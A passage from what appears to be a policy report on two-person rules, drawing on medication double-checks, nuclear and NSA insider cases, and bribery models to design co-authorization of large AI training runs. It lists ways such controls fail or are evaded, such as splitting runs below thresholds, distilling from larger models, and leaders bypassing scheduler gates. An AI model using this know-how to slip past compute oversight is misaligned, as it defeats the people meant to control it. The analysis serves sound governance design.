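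### What happens when nurses check each other

In hospitals that require double-checking, a second nurse verifies the patient, the drug and other key details before anyone gives the dose. Drug errors are common enough that researchers can compare error rates with and without the second check.

Research on double-checking medication has produced disappointing results. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a review by Koyama, Maddox and Li (2020), found only one high-quality study in which double-checking was associated with fewer errors. No study found a difference in harm to patients. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that the review had only three good-quality studies to draw on, one of which measured only whether nurses did the checks.

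An older trial did find a benefit. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* reports that the trial found 2.98 errors per 1,000 doses when one nurse checked and 2.12 when two did. That is 29 percent fewer errors, or one avoided in about 1,160 doses, and the researchers who ran the trial doubted that such a small effect mattered clinically.

*Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), an observational study, suggests why the benefit is hard to find. Observers recorded how each check went as 298 nurses on nine wards of a children's hospital gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients. A reviewer who didn't know which doses had been double-checked then compared the observations with the patients' records to find errors.

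Hospital policy required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses. For 92.5 percent of these, the check was "primed", meaning the first nurse shared information that could influence the second, such as the dose she had calculated. Only 36 checks, or 1 percent, were independent, and the rest were incomplete or missing. The odds of an error were 11 percent lower with a double-check, but the uncertainty ranged from 35 percent lower to 21 percent higher, so the true effect could easily be zero.

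This is good evidence that primed checks achieve little, but almost no evidence about independent checks, because 36 cases are too few. The comparison group was also small, at 231 doses. More than nine in ten of the required checks took place, so compliance would have looked excellent to an inspector who counted signatures.

For another 1,577 doses, nurses could decide whether to double-check, and they did so for 416. The odds of an error were 29 percent lower for the double-checked doses, with a range from 5 to 46 percent. Perhaps people check better when they have a reason to. But the checks were not assigned at random, and nurses who choose to do an extra check may already be more careful or less rushed.

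Checking also takes a lot of time. Each double-check took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses. If the checks in the older trial had taken as long, avoiding one error would have taken about 124 hours of checking.

Experiments with simulated patients are more encouraging. Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018), in *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, found that double-checking identified more errors than single-checking. The design of the check matters a lot. In a simulation listed in ECRI's *Independent double checks worth the effort if used judiciously and properly*, a second nurse used a checklist to look for drugs meant for the wrong patient. Nurses caught 15 percent of these errors with an ordinary checklist and 80 percent with one that included an instruction to verify the patient's identity. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, in *Published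 Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers*, agreed that good studies were scarce but still advised hospitals to use independent checks selectively. That advice seems right, since hospitals have mostly been testing checks that weren't independent.

Nurses have understandable reasons for doing primed checks. In interviews and observations for *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, staff on children's wards said that they lacked the people and time for independent checks, and that many of those checks seemed pointless. One nurse said of an unchanged dose, "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". The researcher thought the resulting checks were "performative at best". Zhao and colleagues also mention juniors who hesitate to question a senior's work and partners who each leave the responsibility to the other.

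These habits would weaken a two-person rule in any setting. A second person who is asked to approve hundreds of correct actions for every wrong one will tend to stop checking. Checking also adds little if the second person gets all the facts from the first.

The error rates are weak evidence about deliberate wrongdoing. A nurse who has drawn up the wrong dose wants her colleague to find the mistake, whereas a saboteur hides the wrong act, picks a moment when the partner is tired, and chooses a method the partner doesn't understand. Hospital detection rates therefore probably overstate how often a second person would catch sabotage. But a second person can deter a saboteur who fears discovery, a benefit that trials of medication checks can't measure because honest mistakes can't be deterred. The trials also leave out the possibility that the second person has agreed to help the saboteur.

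### Pairs that fail together

Ten years after their exchange about guards, Bunn and Sagan wrote *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014), which draws ten lessons from failures at nuclear sites, banks, intelligence agencies and elsewhere. Several of the lessons concern people whose employers trusted them to act as safeguards.

In 2004 thieves stole £26 million from the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland. Opening the vault required two managers, so the thieves kidnapped the families of two managers and forced both to help. Prosecutors charged one manager as a willing participant, but he was acquitted. Even if the two managers were independent in every way a personnel office could check, a single gang could threaten both families, which made coercion a shared cause of failure. Screening for loyalty doesn't solve this problem, because a loyal employee may give in to save a child.

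In October 1984 two Sikh bodyguards assassinated the Indian prime minister, Indira Gandhi. That June her government had sent forces against Sikh separatists in the Golden Temple at Amritsar. Officials suggested moving Sikh guards to the outer perimeter of her compound, but she refused because it would damage her reputation as a secular leader. One killer was a longstanding favorite of hers and the other was new to the job. The second guard gave her no protection, apparently because the same events had turned both men against her.

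Security specialists tend to discount conspiracies among insiders. In a survey of specialists in countries with weapons-usable material, most respondents considered a lone insider a highly credible threat, but none said the same of a group. Yet in 1998 a group of insiders at a Russian nuclear weapons facility tried to steal 18.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, potentially enough for a bomb. Bunn and Sagan also cite a database of insider crimes in which about 10 percent were conspiracies. In the same database, guards committed 41 percent of the insider thefts from guarded non-nuclear facilities.

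The 10 percent figure shows that insiders do conspire, but it doesn't give the chance that a two-person rule will fail. In many of the places where these crimes happened, one insider may have been enough. Requiring a partner would stop some lone offenders, so the share of conspiracies among the remaining crimes would rise even if the total fell. The database also leaves out people who wanted a partner and gave up. A guide to worst practices collects failures by design, so it can show how safeguards break down but not how often.

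The guide also shows that a partner who is careless for a few minutes can give the other person enough time to defeat a seal. Researchers tested 120 types of seal in common commercial and government use and defeated all of them in ways the usual inspections would have missed. It took them about five minutes on average, with materials from a hardware store.

### The price of a supervisor

A standard economic model of a checker who might take a bribe comes from Jean Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986). The model has three parties: an owner, a worker, and a supervisor whom the owner pays to watch the worker.

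The owner sees how much the worker produces but not how hard the work was. On an easy day the worker can meet the target with little effort, and would like the owner to believe the day was hard. The supervisor sometimes finds proof of whether the day was easy or hard. In Tirole's model the supervisor can conceal this proof but can't forge it. The worker therefore has a reason to pay the supervisor to conceal proof that would cost the worker money.

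The owner can respond by rewarding the supervisor for the proof at least as much as the worker would pay to hide it. The owner can also reduce what the worker gains from concealment, for example by making the worker's pay depend less on results, which leaves less money for a bribe. Tirole showed that in this setting the owner loses nothing by choosing a contract under which no bribe takes place, because the owner could have written into the contract anything the other two could arrange in secret.

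In a simplified example with invented numbers, concealing a violation is worth $1 million to the person who commits it, and a bribe loses half its value because both sides have to disguise it. The supervisor can gain at most the equivalent of $500,000 from a bribe, so the reward for reporting must exceed that. If the supervisor also faces a 10 percent chance of exposure and a $2 million penalty, the expected loss is $200,000 and a reward of just over $300,000 is enough. The reward must grow with the stakes, but few organizations arrange this, and missile officers at Malmstrom who reported a friend could expect extra shifts.

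People are less calculating than this. Many supervisors would refuse any bribe, and others would keep quiet without one, out of friendship or because they expect a favor in return. Such favors are easier to exchange when two people work together for years, since each can punish the other for breaking the bargain. Large rewards for reporting also create problems. A supervisor who can forge evidence could collect a reward for a false accusation, and even an honest supervisor might let a small violation grow because reporting it later would bring a larger reward.

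Most seriously, the owner in Tirole's model wants to know the truth. If the owner ordered the violation, nobody inside the organization will pay the supervisor for proof of it, and the supervisor works for the person the proof would incriminate. An outside body then has to employ the supervisor and pay the reward.

### Choosing a partner

Tirole's worker has only one supervisor to bribe. A wrongdoer who can choose among colleagues is in a much stronger position.

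Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that a wrongdoer needs one accomplice and has ten possible partners, each willing with probability 0.05, independently of the others. If a supervisor assigns one of the ten, the chance that the partner is willing is 0.05. If the wrongdoer can ask all ten without risk, the chance that at least one is willing is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.40. The rule and the people's honesty are the same in both cases, but free choice makes finding an accomplice about eight times as likely.

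Asking is rarely free of risk, however. Suppose that half of those who refuse also report the approach, and that a report ends the search. Each approach then leads to agreement with probability 0.05, to a report with probability 0.475, and to a silent refusal with probability 0.475. Only after a silent refusal can the wrongdoer try someone else. The chance of eventual success is

0.05 × (1 + 0.475 + 0.475² + … + 0.475⁹) ≈ 0.095.

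About 90 percent of such searches end with a report. Many people who understood those odds would never start.

Reporting lowers the wrongdoer's chance of success here more than better screening would, but only if the reporting rate is fairly high. If screening halved the number of willing colleagues but nobody reported an approach, the chance would fall only from 40 percent to about 22 percent. If screening stayed the same and only one refusal in ten led to a report, the chance would be about 27 percent.

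The weakest assumption is that the wrongdoer asks people at random. In practice he knows his colleagues. He might start with a friend who has money troubles, or test somebody by asking for a small favor, such as not recording an absence, and propose something worse only if that goes well. If the first person he picks is 50% likely to agree, the risk of a report hardly matters. Colleagues are also much less likely to report a request for a small favor than an open proposal. So a workplace where people routinely cover for one another is dangerous even if none of them would agree to sabotage when first asked.

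### Four conditions for a strong rule

A second person stops a wrongdoer by noticing the act and then intervening. If the chance of noticing is 0.8 and the chance of intervening after noticing is also 0.8, the second person stops 64 percent of attempts. If either chance falls to 0.2, that drops to 16 percent, and it would reach only 20 percent even if the other were certain. A strong rule keeps both chances high and prevents the wrongdoer from picking a partner for whom either is low.

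The second person must be competent, meaning able to recognize a wrong act from facts that the first person didn't supply. The hospital evidence suggests that organizations easily stop meeting this condition while their records still look perfect. Meeting it is also labor-intensive, because a truly independent check repeats part of the work. In a specialized field, the only people able to do the check may be the wrongdoer's closest colleagues. An organization can partly avoid this problem by making the check easy enough for an outsider with some training, as the wrong-patient checklist did.

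Partners also need separate interests. They should not share a bonus, a deadline or a boss who wants the violation, and the second person should lose nothing by objecting. But complete separation tempts the checker to refuse too often, because they gain nothing when legitimate work goes ahead and take the blame when something goes wrong. The organization then has a reason to get rid of the checker or work around the rule. Paying the checker the same whatever they decide, and letting a third party review refusals, would reduce that temptation.

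Someone other than the participants should assign the partners, preferably at random and shortly before the work begins. Late assignment leaves a wrongdoer less time to recruit a partner or coerce one by kidnapping their family. The organization must control swaps, because a wrongdoer who can trade shifts can choose a partner. Assignment also gives no protection against whoever draws up the roster. Rotating partners breaks up exchanges of favors, but in nuclear work it also makes people worse at noticing that a colleague has started drinking, because they see each other less often.

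Finally, a person who refuses an approach must be able to report it safely. The report should go to somebody outside the wrongdoer's chain of command, and making it shouldn't lead to extra shifts or a damaged career. Requiring people to report doesn't ensure that they will. Bunn and Sagan describe Sharif Mobley, who worked at five American nuclear power plants before his arrest in Yemen over alleged links to al-Qaeda. He had told fellow union members that "if a holy war comes, look out". The rules required workers to report suspicious behavior, but apparently none did.

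If someone reports that a colleague tried to recruit them into wrongdoing, the report will often be hard to prove, because a careful wrongdoer leaves room to say it was a joke. Punishing people on one colleague's word would be unfair and would invite false accusations. The report can still help without a punishment if it leads the organization to separate the two people and look more closely.

An organization could test its reporting by staging approaches to staff without warning them. At the Y-12 nuclear weapons complex in Tennessee, the security contractor's managers told guards up to three weeks in advance which buildings mock attackers would target, and the guards earned "outstanding" scores. Staged approaches might damage trust among colleagues, and staff may treat them differently from real ones. But they would give the organization a measured reporting rate to replace the guess of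 one half.

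## The same rules in pathogen laboratories and at the NSA

American officials have twice considered applying the nuclear rules outside nuclear weapons. After the 2001 anthrax letters, they debated a reliability program for everyone who works with dangerous pathogens, but their scientific advisers recommended against it. After Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013, the National Security Agency (NSA) announced a two-person rule for its system administrators. Eight years later, its inspector general reported that two-person controls were still not properly in place.

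### The anthrax letters

In the autumn of 2001, letters containing anthrax spores infected 22 people and killed five. In 2008 the FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who worked on anthrax vaccines at the Army's infectious-disease institute in Maryland. Ivins killed himself that July, before prosecutors could charge him, so the case never went to trial.

Part of the case against Ivins was that the spores in the letters shared several mutations with spores in a flask he kept. Investigators also pointed to the long evenings he had spent alone in his laboratory shortly before the mailings. But other people had access to spores from the flask. In 2011 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, concluded that the science alone couldn't establish where the letter spores came from. The committee took no position on whether Ivins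 was guilty.

If the FBI was right, the sender was a trusted insider who worked alone, which is the threat the two-person rule is meant to stop. If it was wrong, the sender probably still had access to laboratory material, but nobody knows whether that person had help or had passed any screening. The case is therefore a good reason to take the threat from laboratory insiders seriously, but much weaker evidence about which safeguard would have stopped this sender.

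### Why the advisers opposed a national program

"Select agents" are pathogens and toxins that could severely harm people, animals or crops. Before 2001, the federal rules on them dealt mainly with shipping. In 2002, Congress extended the rules to everyone who possesses or uses a select agent. Anyone who needed unescorted access then had to pass a Security Risk Assessment, mainly a search of federal databases for crimes, terrorist ties and immigration status.

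After the FBI named an American scientist, the government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts, whether to go further. The board answered in *Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents* (2009) that a national program like the PRP was "unnecessary at this time". Individual laboratories could set up their own, and some federal ones already had.

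The Board's best argument was that nobody knew how to predict who would be dangerous. It listed the traits it would want in a scientist, such as emotional stability and freedom from vulnerability to coercion, and then looked for ways to measure them. Psychological tests often detect major mental illness, but the Board thought identifying malicious intent was extremely difficult, if not impossible. It called credit checks "essentially meaningless" because the people in these laboratories range from graduate students to tenured professors, whose finances have little in common. There was also no objective way to decide from any of these results whether someone was reliable. The PRP relies on a commander's judgment for that decision, but a university has nobody with comparable authority over its staff.

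The Board also worried that a program could harm the research. The first reliability programs covered people in secret work who were used to strict security. Nearly all research on select agents is unclassified, and much of it takes place in universities that share materials freely. Security clearances are expensive and typically take months. Talented young scientists might choose another field, or the work might move to countries with looser rules, and the United States would then have fewer vaccines and treatments. The Board thought that burdensome measures could also raise the insider risk by isolating these researchers from other scientists. It concluded that a program might do more harm to public health and security than insiders would.

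That conclusion depends on the insider risk being small, and the Board had little evidence about it. It judged the risk "very likely to be quite small" from history, but nobody had briefed it on the personnel side of the anthrax investigation, the case that had prompted the question. It was also reassured that fewer than 1 percent of applicants failed the Security Risk Assessment, which it saw as a sign that laboratories were already turning unsuitable people away or that such people didn't apply. But like the PRP's removal rate, the figure could reflect either good recruits or poor detection.

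The Board also didn't hold its preferred remedy to the standard it applied to psychological tests. It favored engaged leaders, close teamwork and a sense of shared responsibility, mainly because the people it consulted kept recommending them. These may well help, but at Malmstrom close relationships among officers were part of the reason nobody reported the cheating. The Board saw some of this difficulty, and wanted laboratories to dispel the idea that reporting a colleague was "snitching" and to tell students in advance whom they could approach with concerns about a senior scientist.

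The National Research Council's *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009) put more weight on what happens after hiring. It noted that people accused or convicted in several major American terrorism and espionage cases had already passed screening, so it dealt separately with how to monitor staff once they have access. One of its guiding principles was that every scientific community treats the misuse of biological materials as taboo. This is probably true and helps explain why cases are so rare, but a taboo is least likely to restrain the few people a reliability program is supposed to find.

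The two-person rule was unpopular too. *Public Consultation on Personnel Reliability*, NSABB's slides on its April 2009 meeting with outside experts, lists a "general lack of support for the two person rule" among its themes. One plausible objection is that each experiment would expose an additional person to the pathogen. Another is that few people are qualified to work in the most secure laboratories, so pairing them would considerably reduce the number of experiments. A partner can still help a colleague who faints or tears a protective suit, but noticing that somebody is in trouble is much easier than noticing that a tube has gone into the wrong rack.

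The government later settled on something between a records check and a full PRP. The Board had complained that the same stringent controls applied to agents of very different danger, and in 2012 new federal rules created a top tier for the most dangerous, including the anthrax bacterium. Laboratories that hold these agents have to assess people's suitability before giving them access, keep assessing them afterwards, and have procedures for staff to report concerns about themselves and their colleagues. The rules took continuous evaluation and peer reporting from nuclear work, but they impose no general two-person requirement and leave most of the method to each laboratory.

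### The NSA after Snowden

Snowden worked for the NSA as a contract system administrator. System administrators maintain an organization's computers and so have much wider access than ordinary users. General Keith Alexander, the NSA's director, told Congress in June 2013 that the agency had about 1,000 of them (The Washington Times, 2013). According to Defense Department auditors, a contractor in Hawaii removed about 1.5 million classified and sensitive documents between August 2012 and May 2013, an average of roughly 5,000 a day.

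In July Alexander announced that two administrators would have to work at the same time to reach key information, according to Democracy Now!'s *NSA Chief* (2013). The agency had also locked its server rooms and now required a two-person team to enter, according to a press report quoted by the security expert Bruce Schneier in *NSA Implements Two-Man Control for Sysadmins*. Alexander warned that the change would take time because there were some 15,000 sites to fix. If all 1,000 administrators had worked in pairs, each pair would have had about 30 sites to cover.

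The announcement combined two different controls. Requiring people to enter server rooms in pairs stops one person from removing a disk or plugging in a device unseen. It does little to stop an administrator from copying files over the network from a desk elsewhere. For that, the agency would need a second person to watch or approve what the administrator does on the system. Nearly all the public evidence about whether the NSA carried out its rule concerns access to server rooms.

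The fullest evidence comes from an audit that Congress requested, Department of Defense Inspector General's *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016). It was secret until June 2017, when a Freedom of Information Act request produced a redacted version, according to Government Executive (2017). The NSA had drawn up 40 security measures after the leak, and in June 2015 it told Congress that it had completed 34. The auditors chose seven that they thought addressed the higher risks. In the redacted copy held by the National Security Archive, their findings were:

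| Measure | Auditors' finding |
|---|---|
| New model for administrators, with tiers of access | Effective |
| Count of administrators, and removal of access from those who didn't need it | Effective |
| Two-person access to data centers and machine rooms | Partial |
| Two-stage authentication for administrators | Partial |
| Technology to monitor privileged users | Not effective |
| Fewer people with privileged access | Not effective |
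| Fewer people allowed to move data on removable media | Not effective |

Two-stage authentication makes one person prove his or her identity twice, so it is not a two-person rule. None of the seven measures required two administrators to act together on the system, so the audit can't show whether the agency ever put into practice the two-person rule Alexander announced.

The auditors visited four sites and credited the NSA with progress on controlling who entered the rooms. But they also found unlocked server racks at three of the sites, no guidance on managing keys, and too little oversight of people and equipment inside the rooms. These faults weaken the two-person rule for entry, because two people can enter together as required and then work in different aisles, where each can reach the unlocked racks unobserved.

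The agency also couldn't make sure that everyone with special powers had a partner, because it had lost track of who held those powers. Before the leak it had listed its privileged users in a manually kept spreadsheet, which it no longer had when the auditors asked for it. Its list of "data transfer agents", the people allowed to move data on removable media, had become corrupted in the months before the leak. In early 2014 the NSA made everyone apply again for that permission. It treated the number of applications as a reduction from an earlier estimate that it couldn't support, and declared the measure complete. The number of approved agents then rose over the following year.

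NSA managers called their progress "a good news story" and said they had acted in a hurry because the danger was urgent. The auditors accepted that, but thought the agency had still needed a plan with a way to measure whether each step was finished. The agency did not assess the risks to its systems until April 2016, nearly three years after the leak. Officials also reported some measures as complete before writing the internal reports on them.

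Later reports suggest that the problem lasted. Nextgov's *NSA Hasn’t Implemented Post-Snowden Security Fixes, Audit Finds* (2018) describes the first public summary by the NSA's inspector general, which listed two-person access among the significant problems still outstanding. Defense One (2019) reported the same finding. NSA OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* for April to September 2021 again states that two-person access controls "are not properly implemented for data centers and equipment rooms."

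The repetition shows that the agency had not satisfied its inspectors in all that time, though it may have improved. The public summaries don't report how many sites failed or how badly, and the same sentence would be true if the failures had fallen from a hundred rooms to five. The 2016 auditors also didn't choose their four sites at random. Still, the agency had a large budget, a recent disaster and an order from its director, and it couldn't fully implement a simple rule about doors.

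These reports also don't show how well the rule works when people follow it, because, as with nuclear weapons, nobody hears about the wrongdoing it prevents.

### What differs from nuclear work

Four differences help to explain why the rules were harder to apply in these settings.

| | Nuclear weapons | Pathogens | NSA computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the sensitive act discrete? | Often, as when someone opens a panel or turns a key | Seldom, because growing and dividing cultures is daily work | Seldom, because administrators use their powers all day |
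| Can a partner see what is being done? | Usually, with the right training | Partly, because different samples can look alike | Only through screens and logs |
| Can anyone count the material? | Yes, by serial number | Containers yes, organisms no | Copies leave the originals in place |
| How much routine work would the rule slow? | Mainly work on weapons and critical parts | Potentially most experiments | Potentially most system maintenance |

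The differences between the columns are large, although the nuclear column makes the nuclear case look slightly better than it is. Minot's crews lost track of six warheads that had serial numbers, and one person may not notice when their partner sets a part slightly wrong.

A discrete act gives the second person a definite moment to pay attention, and an organization can sometimes create such a moment in continuous work. A laboratory could require two people to open the freezer that holds its reference stocks, and let scientists work alone with less dangerous material. The NSA could require a second person whenever someone copies data onto removable media, which is probably a better use of that person's time than watching routine maintenance. Schneier mentions the older case of John Walker, a Navy warrant officer who sold encryption keys to the Soviet Union. The Navy responded by putting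 key material under two-person control. The rule fit more naturally there because the keys were physical items that a custodian could lock up and sign for.

Such a moment helps only if people can't easily bypass it. A scientist who already has a working culture on the bench doesn't need to open the freezer, and an administrator may be able to send files out over the network.

Even a partner who watches closely may not understand what he sees. An administrator copying a large folder could be backing it up or stealing it, and the command may be the same. The partner would have to know why the copy was needed, preferably from someone other than the person making it. Unlike a laboratory bench, a computer can record every command and block some of them until a second person approves, and this is also possible for training runs. But the measures that the auditors found ineffective included the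 NSA's technology for monitoring privileged users.

Counting matters most after a lapse in the two-person rule. If an airman has been alone with a critical component, the Air Force can test it again before using it. A laboratory has no comparable check for a flask. Someone could take a thousandth of a culture, too little for anyone to miss, and if the organism doubled every hour under good conditions, within ten hours the thief would have as much as the laboratory started with. The Board gave this as one reason for doubting that nuclear methods suited biology. Another was that most of these organisms also occur in nature, where laboratory rules can't protect them. The theft of a file is even harder to detect afterward, because the original doesn't change at all. With both cultures and files, the second person has to stop the theft as it happens, since an inventory the next morning may show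 nothing wrong.

The extra staff time a two-person rule requires depends on how much of the work it covers. If 1,000 NSA administrators spent a quarter of their time on tasks that needed a partner, the agency would need the equivalent of 250 more full-time staff to do the same work. Alexander admitted that the rule "makes our job more difficult", according to *N.S.A. Imposes Rules to Protect Secret Data Stored on Its Networks* (2013). He also planned to encrypt the most sensitive data and sharply limit how many administrators could move it. It would have made sense to limit their number first, because the rule takes less staff time when fewer administrators have that power. But the auditors found that the number of privileged users kept rising.

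Nuclear units face the same temptation to save time, but a lapse can force them to stop using a component until they retest it. The NSA's data centers apparently faced no such penalty, and their servers could keep running while the agency's inspectors reported the same failure repeatedly.

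## What a co-authorization rule for AI training runs would require

A large training run begins when somebody submits a job to a cluster, a group of chips that work together. That submission is a definite act for a second person to approve, whereas the NSA had no such act when it tried to pair administrators, who use their powers all day. To be enforceable, a rule that two people must approve every large run has to define what counts as a run, what the second person must see, and what happens if somebody starts the job without approval.

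Researchers have proposed some of the mechanisms a co-authorization rule would need. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) suggested "shareable execution control", which in its simplest form is a computer that requires several users' passwords to run a program. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposed dividing control of the "start switch" for risky training runs among several parties through digital votes and vetoes, but called the idea speculative.

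*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) makes the closest proposal, an independent supervisor inside each leading AI company who could stop certain acts, including the start of a training run above a stated size. The paper leaves this power to a later stage and for now asks companies only to publish information such as who holds which powers. Three of its four authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have some interest in the outcome.

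The power to stop a training run is weaker than co-authorization, because the run can go ahead if the supervisor says nothing. A missile launch can likewise go ahead if no one stops it before the squadron's timer runs out.

### Which acts need approval

Suppose a law requires co-authorization for training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. A developer could avoid the requirement by splitting the work into three jobs of 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, each continuing from the last. The law should therefore count all the computation used to train a model, and require approval before any job that would take the total past the threshold.

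*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists loopholes that other researchers have identified, and this running total closes some of them. It covers a developer who improves an existing model with a further run below the threshold, or who enlarges a model after training a smaller version. It doesn't cover a developer who uses more computation when people run the model, because the rule applies only to training.

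The remaining loophole is to transfer abilities from a large model to a smaller one, for example by training the smaller one on the larger one's output. The online essay Keep the Future Human defines a measure that counts the computation behind an AI output, including that of every neural network that contributed to it. This measure would be too broad a test for approval, because a student who trained a tiny model on a large model's answers would need an officer's signature. A more practical rule would make developers declare the larger model without adding its computation to the total.

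One approval should cover a training job and its automatic restarts. Chips fail during long runs, and the software then resumes from the last saved copy of the model. If every restart needed a signature, the officer would soon be approving identical requests without reading them, as nurses tend to do with unchanged doses. The developer should need a new approval to raise the computation limit, change the training code, or move the job to a site the officer hasn't approved.

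Honest engineers also need a warning before they cross a legal threshold. Ansari describes a proposal for cloud providers to add up each customer's chip-hours and send warnings at set fractions of that threshold. Providers could do this without access to the customer's code or data.

### One run from request to completion

Suppose Ortiz, who leads a research team, wants to train a model with a trillion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. The team will use 17 trillion tokens of text, a token being a word or part of one. A common rule of thumb for this kind of model is six operations per parameter per token, so the run needs

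6 × 10<sup>12</sup> × 1.7 × 10<sup>13</sup> = 1.02 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

With 25,000 H100 chips working at half their peak speed, the run will take about 94 days.

Ortiz submits a request to Haas, the compliance officer. The request names the employee responsible for the run and describes the model, the computation limit, the site, the training data, the version of the code and any safety tests planned during the run. Haas must not rely on Ortiz's figures alone, so she asks the people who run the cluster how many chips the team has reserved and for how long. If they say 150 days, the reservation would allow about 1.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, 60 percent more than Ortiz declared. The difference may have an innocent explanation, such as time for repairs, but Haas should find out the reason before she signs.

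The law also has to list the grounds on which Haas can refuse a run. If it tells her to check the declared size, the required tests and the site, a competent person can usually decide within days, and Ortiz can appeal. Merely telling her to approve safe runs would give her a general power over the company's research and leave no standard for reviewing her decisions.

Haas approves the run by signing the request with a cryptographic key, a secret number that lets a computer confirm who signed a file. She keeps the key on a device the company doesn't control. Her signature is valid only for that request, up to its computation limit and until a set date. The cluster's job scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to chips, holds any large job until it has valid signatures from both Ortiz and Haas.

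The scheduler must also reject a request if the same person has signed it twice. *ContextNest* (2026), which concerns documents that AI systems use, similarly bars people from approving their own work. The software enforces this rule where the change takes effect, not in the menus that users see. The place of enforcement matters for a training cluster too, because an engineer can easily bypass a menu by typing a command.

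If Haas doesn't answer, the job should wait. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a design for controlling AI agents in businesses, lets a person approve or reject an action that needs human approval. If no one answers in time, the software cancels the action or holds it. The law could give Haas five working days, then pass the request to a deputy if she hasn't answered.

Once the run starts, Haas has to check that it matches the request. Each week she compares the chip-hours used with the plan. The cluster's power use is a rough second measure, though she can't tell AI training from other heavy computing by power use alone.

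To check what the chips are computing, Haas could use proof-of-learning, in which the developer regularly saves copies of the model and records which data it used between them. An inspector picks some of these segments at random, repeats the training and compares the results. Suppose the developer saves 10,000 copies and one segment in a hundred used undeclared data. Repeating 300 segments would have about a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup>) of catching at least one that used undeclared data, and would take about 3 percent as much computation as the whole run. Ansari considers such methods immature, and they can't reveal a job that the developer ran elsewhere and never recorded.

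In the sixth week, Ortiz asks to add three trillion tokens, which would bring the total to 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. That requires a new approval, but the run can continue up to its current limit while Haas considers the request. When the run ends, she records the computation used and a digital fingerprint of the finished model, and cancels any unused allowance. Any later training of the same model starts from the recorded total.

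### When there is no time for a second signature

Training runs need far fewer emergency exceptions than work on nuclear weapons does, because a three-month run can nearly always wait a day. A commercial deadline should not count as an emergency, just as the Air Force does not count a war plan exercise as one.

Any responsible engineer should be able to pause a run without asking Haas, since the team can normally resume from a saved copy. If the approval system breaks down, an approved run could continue for a day or two under its existing limit and then pause. If intruders get into the cluster and the company wants to move the job elsewhere, Haas or her deputy should approve the new site before the job restarts.

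The officer's emergency powers also need limits. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a short emergency stop that only an outside body can extend, and a right to a fast appeal. Without such limits, a cautious officer could delay a legitimate run for months by never reaching a decision.

### What happens if nobody approves

The same approval can be a formality or a real obstacle, depending on what enforces it.

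| Where the approval is recorded | What happens without it | Who could get around it | Is it available? |
|---|---|---|---|
| On a form | The job runs, and someone may notice later | Anyone able to submit a job | Yes |
| In the job scheduler | The job waits | Administrators, or executives who give them orders | Companies could build it with ordinary software |
| In the chips | The chips don't run the job | Someone who defeats the hardware, obtains the keys or uses other chips | No prototype exists |

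A signed authorization form helps guard against mistakes and gives investigators someone to question. But a person who intends to break the law can covertly start a training run without one, and an auditor who checks forms for signatures will miss it.

The scheduler can stop Ortiz from acting alone. It protects much less against the company's leaders, who employ the administrators and can tell them to change the software or start the job directly on the machines. Doing so would at least involve more people. An outside inspector could compare the scheduler's records with the cluster's power use and check regularly that nobody has altered the gate.

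Approval built into the chips would be much harder to avoid. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a scheme in which the chips for a frontier run would start working only after every party had cryptographically approved the workload. Ansari compares this kind of control to the two-person rule but rates it speculative, the lowest of four grades of readiness. Nobody has settled who should hold the keys, who should choose the signatories, or what happens when a signatory doesn't respond.

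*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* compares a co-authorization system to the permissive action links on nuclear weapons. A permissive action link works by keeping a code from the people at the weapon, so the comparison holds only if someone outside the company keeps one of the two keys. If the company keeps both, the system is closer to two colleagues each holding a key.

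Limiting how much a chip computes is probably easier than controlling which job it runs. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes putting thousands of small security blocks in each new AI chip, each of which would stop essential operations unless it received an up-to-date license. Ansari describes a version in which the license sets a computing allowance that shrinks with use. Haas could then release about 4 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP to each of Ortiz's 25,000 chips. The run would stop when the chips had used their allowances, though Haas wouldn't know what they had computed.

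*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) goes further and proposes devices that could require regular tests of a model during training and halt the run if its abilities passed a set limit. Ansari cites an estimate that controls like these would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that chips with them would take another four years to spread widely. If work began now, those chips would be widespread by roughly 2032 to 2034, and older chips would still lack the controls.

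### Who should employ the officer

Haas could work for the developer, a national regulator or an international body.

| | Company | National regulator | International body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | The developer | Taxpayers, or all developers through a levy | Member states |
| Who can dismiss the officer? | Executives or the board | The regulator | The international body |
| How competent is the officer likely to be? | Very, with daily knowledge of the systems | Depends on whether public pay can compete | The same, with nationality limits possibly shrinking the pool |
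| How easy is access to secrets? | Easy | Possible, if the law compels it | Difficult, because states fear espionage |
| Who receives reports of violations? | Executives or the board | The regulator | The states in the agreement |

A company's own officer would be the easiest co-authorizer to appoint and would probably understand the work best. She could stop an engineer who wanted to misuse the cluster. But if the chief executive wanted a covert run, she would have to refuse the person who controls her job and then report him, perhaps to a board that agreed with him.

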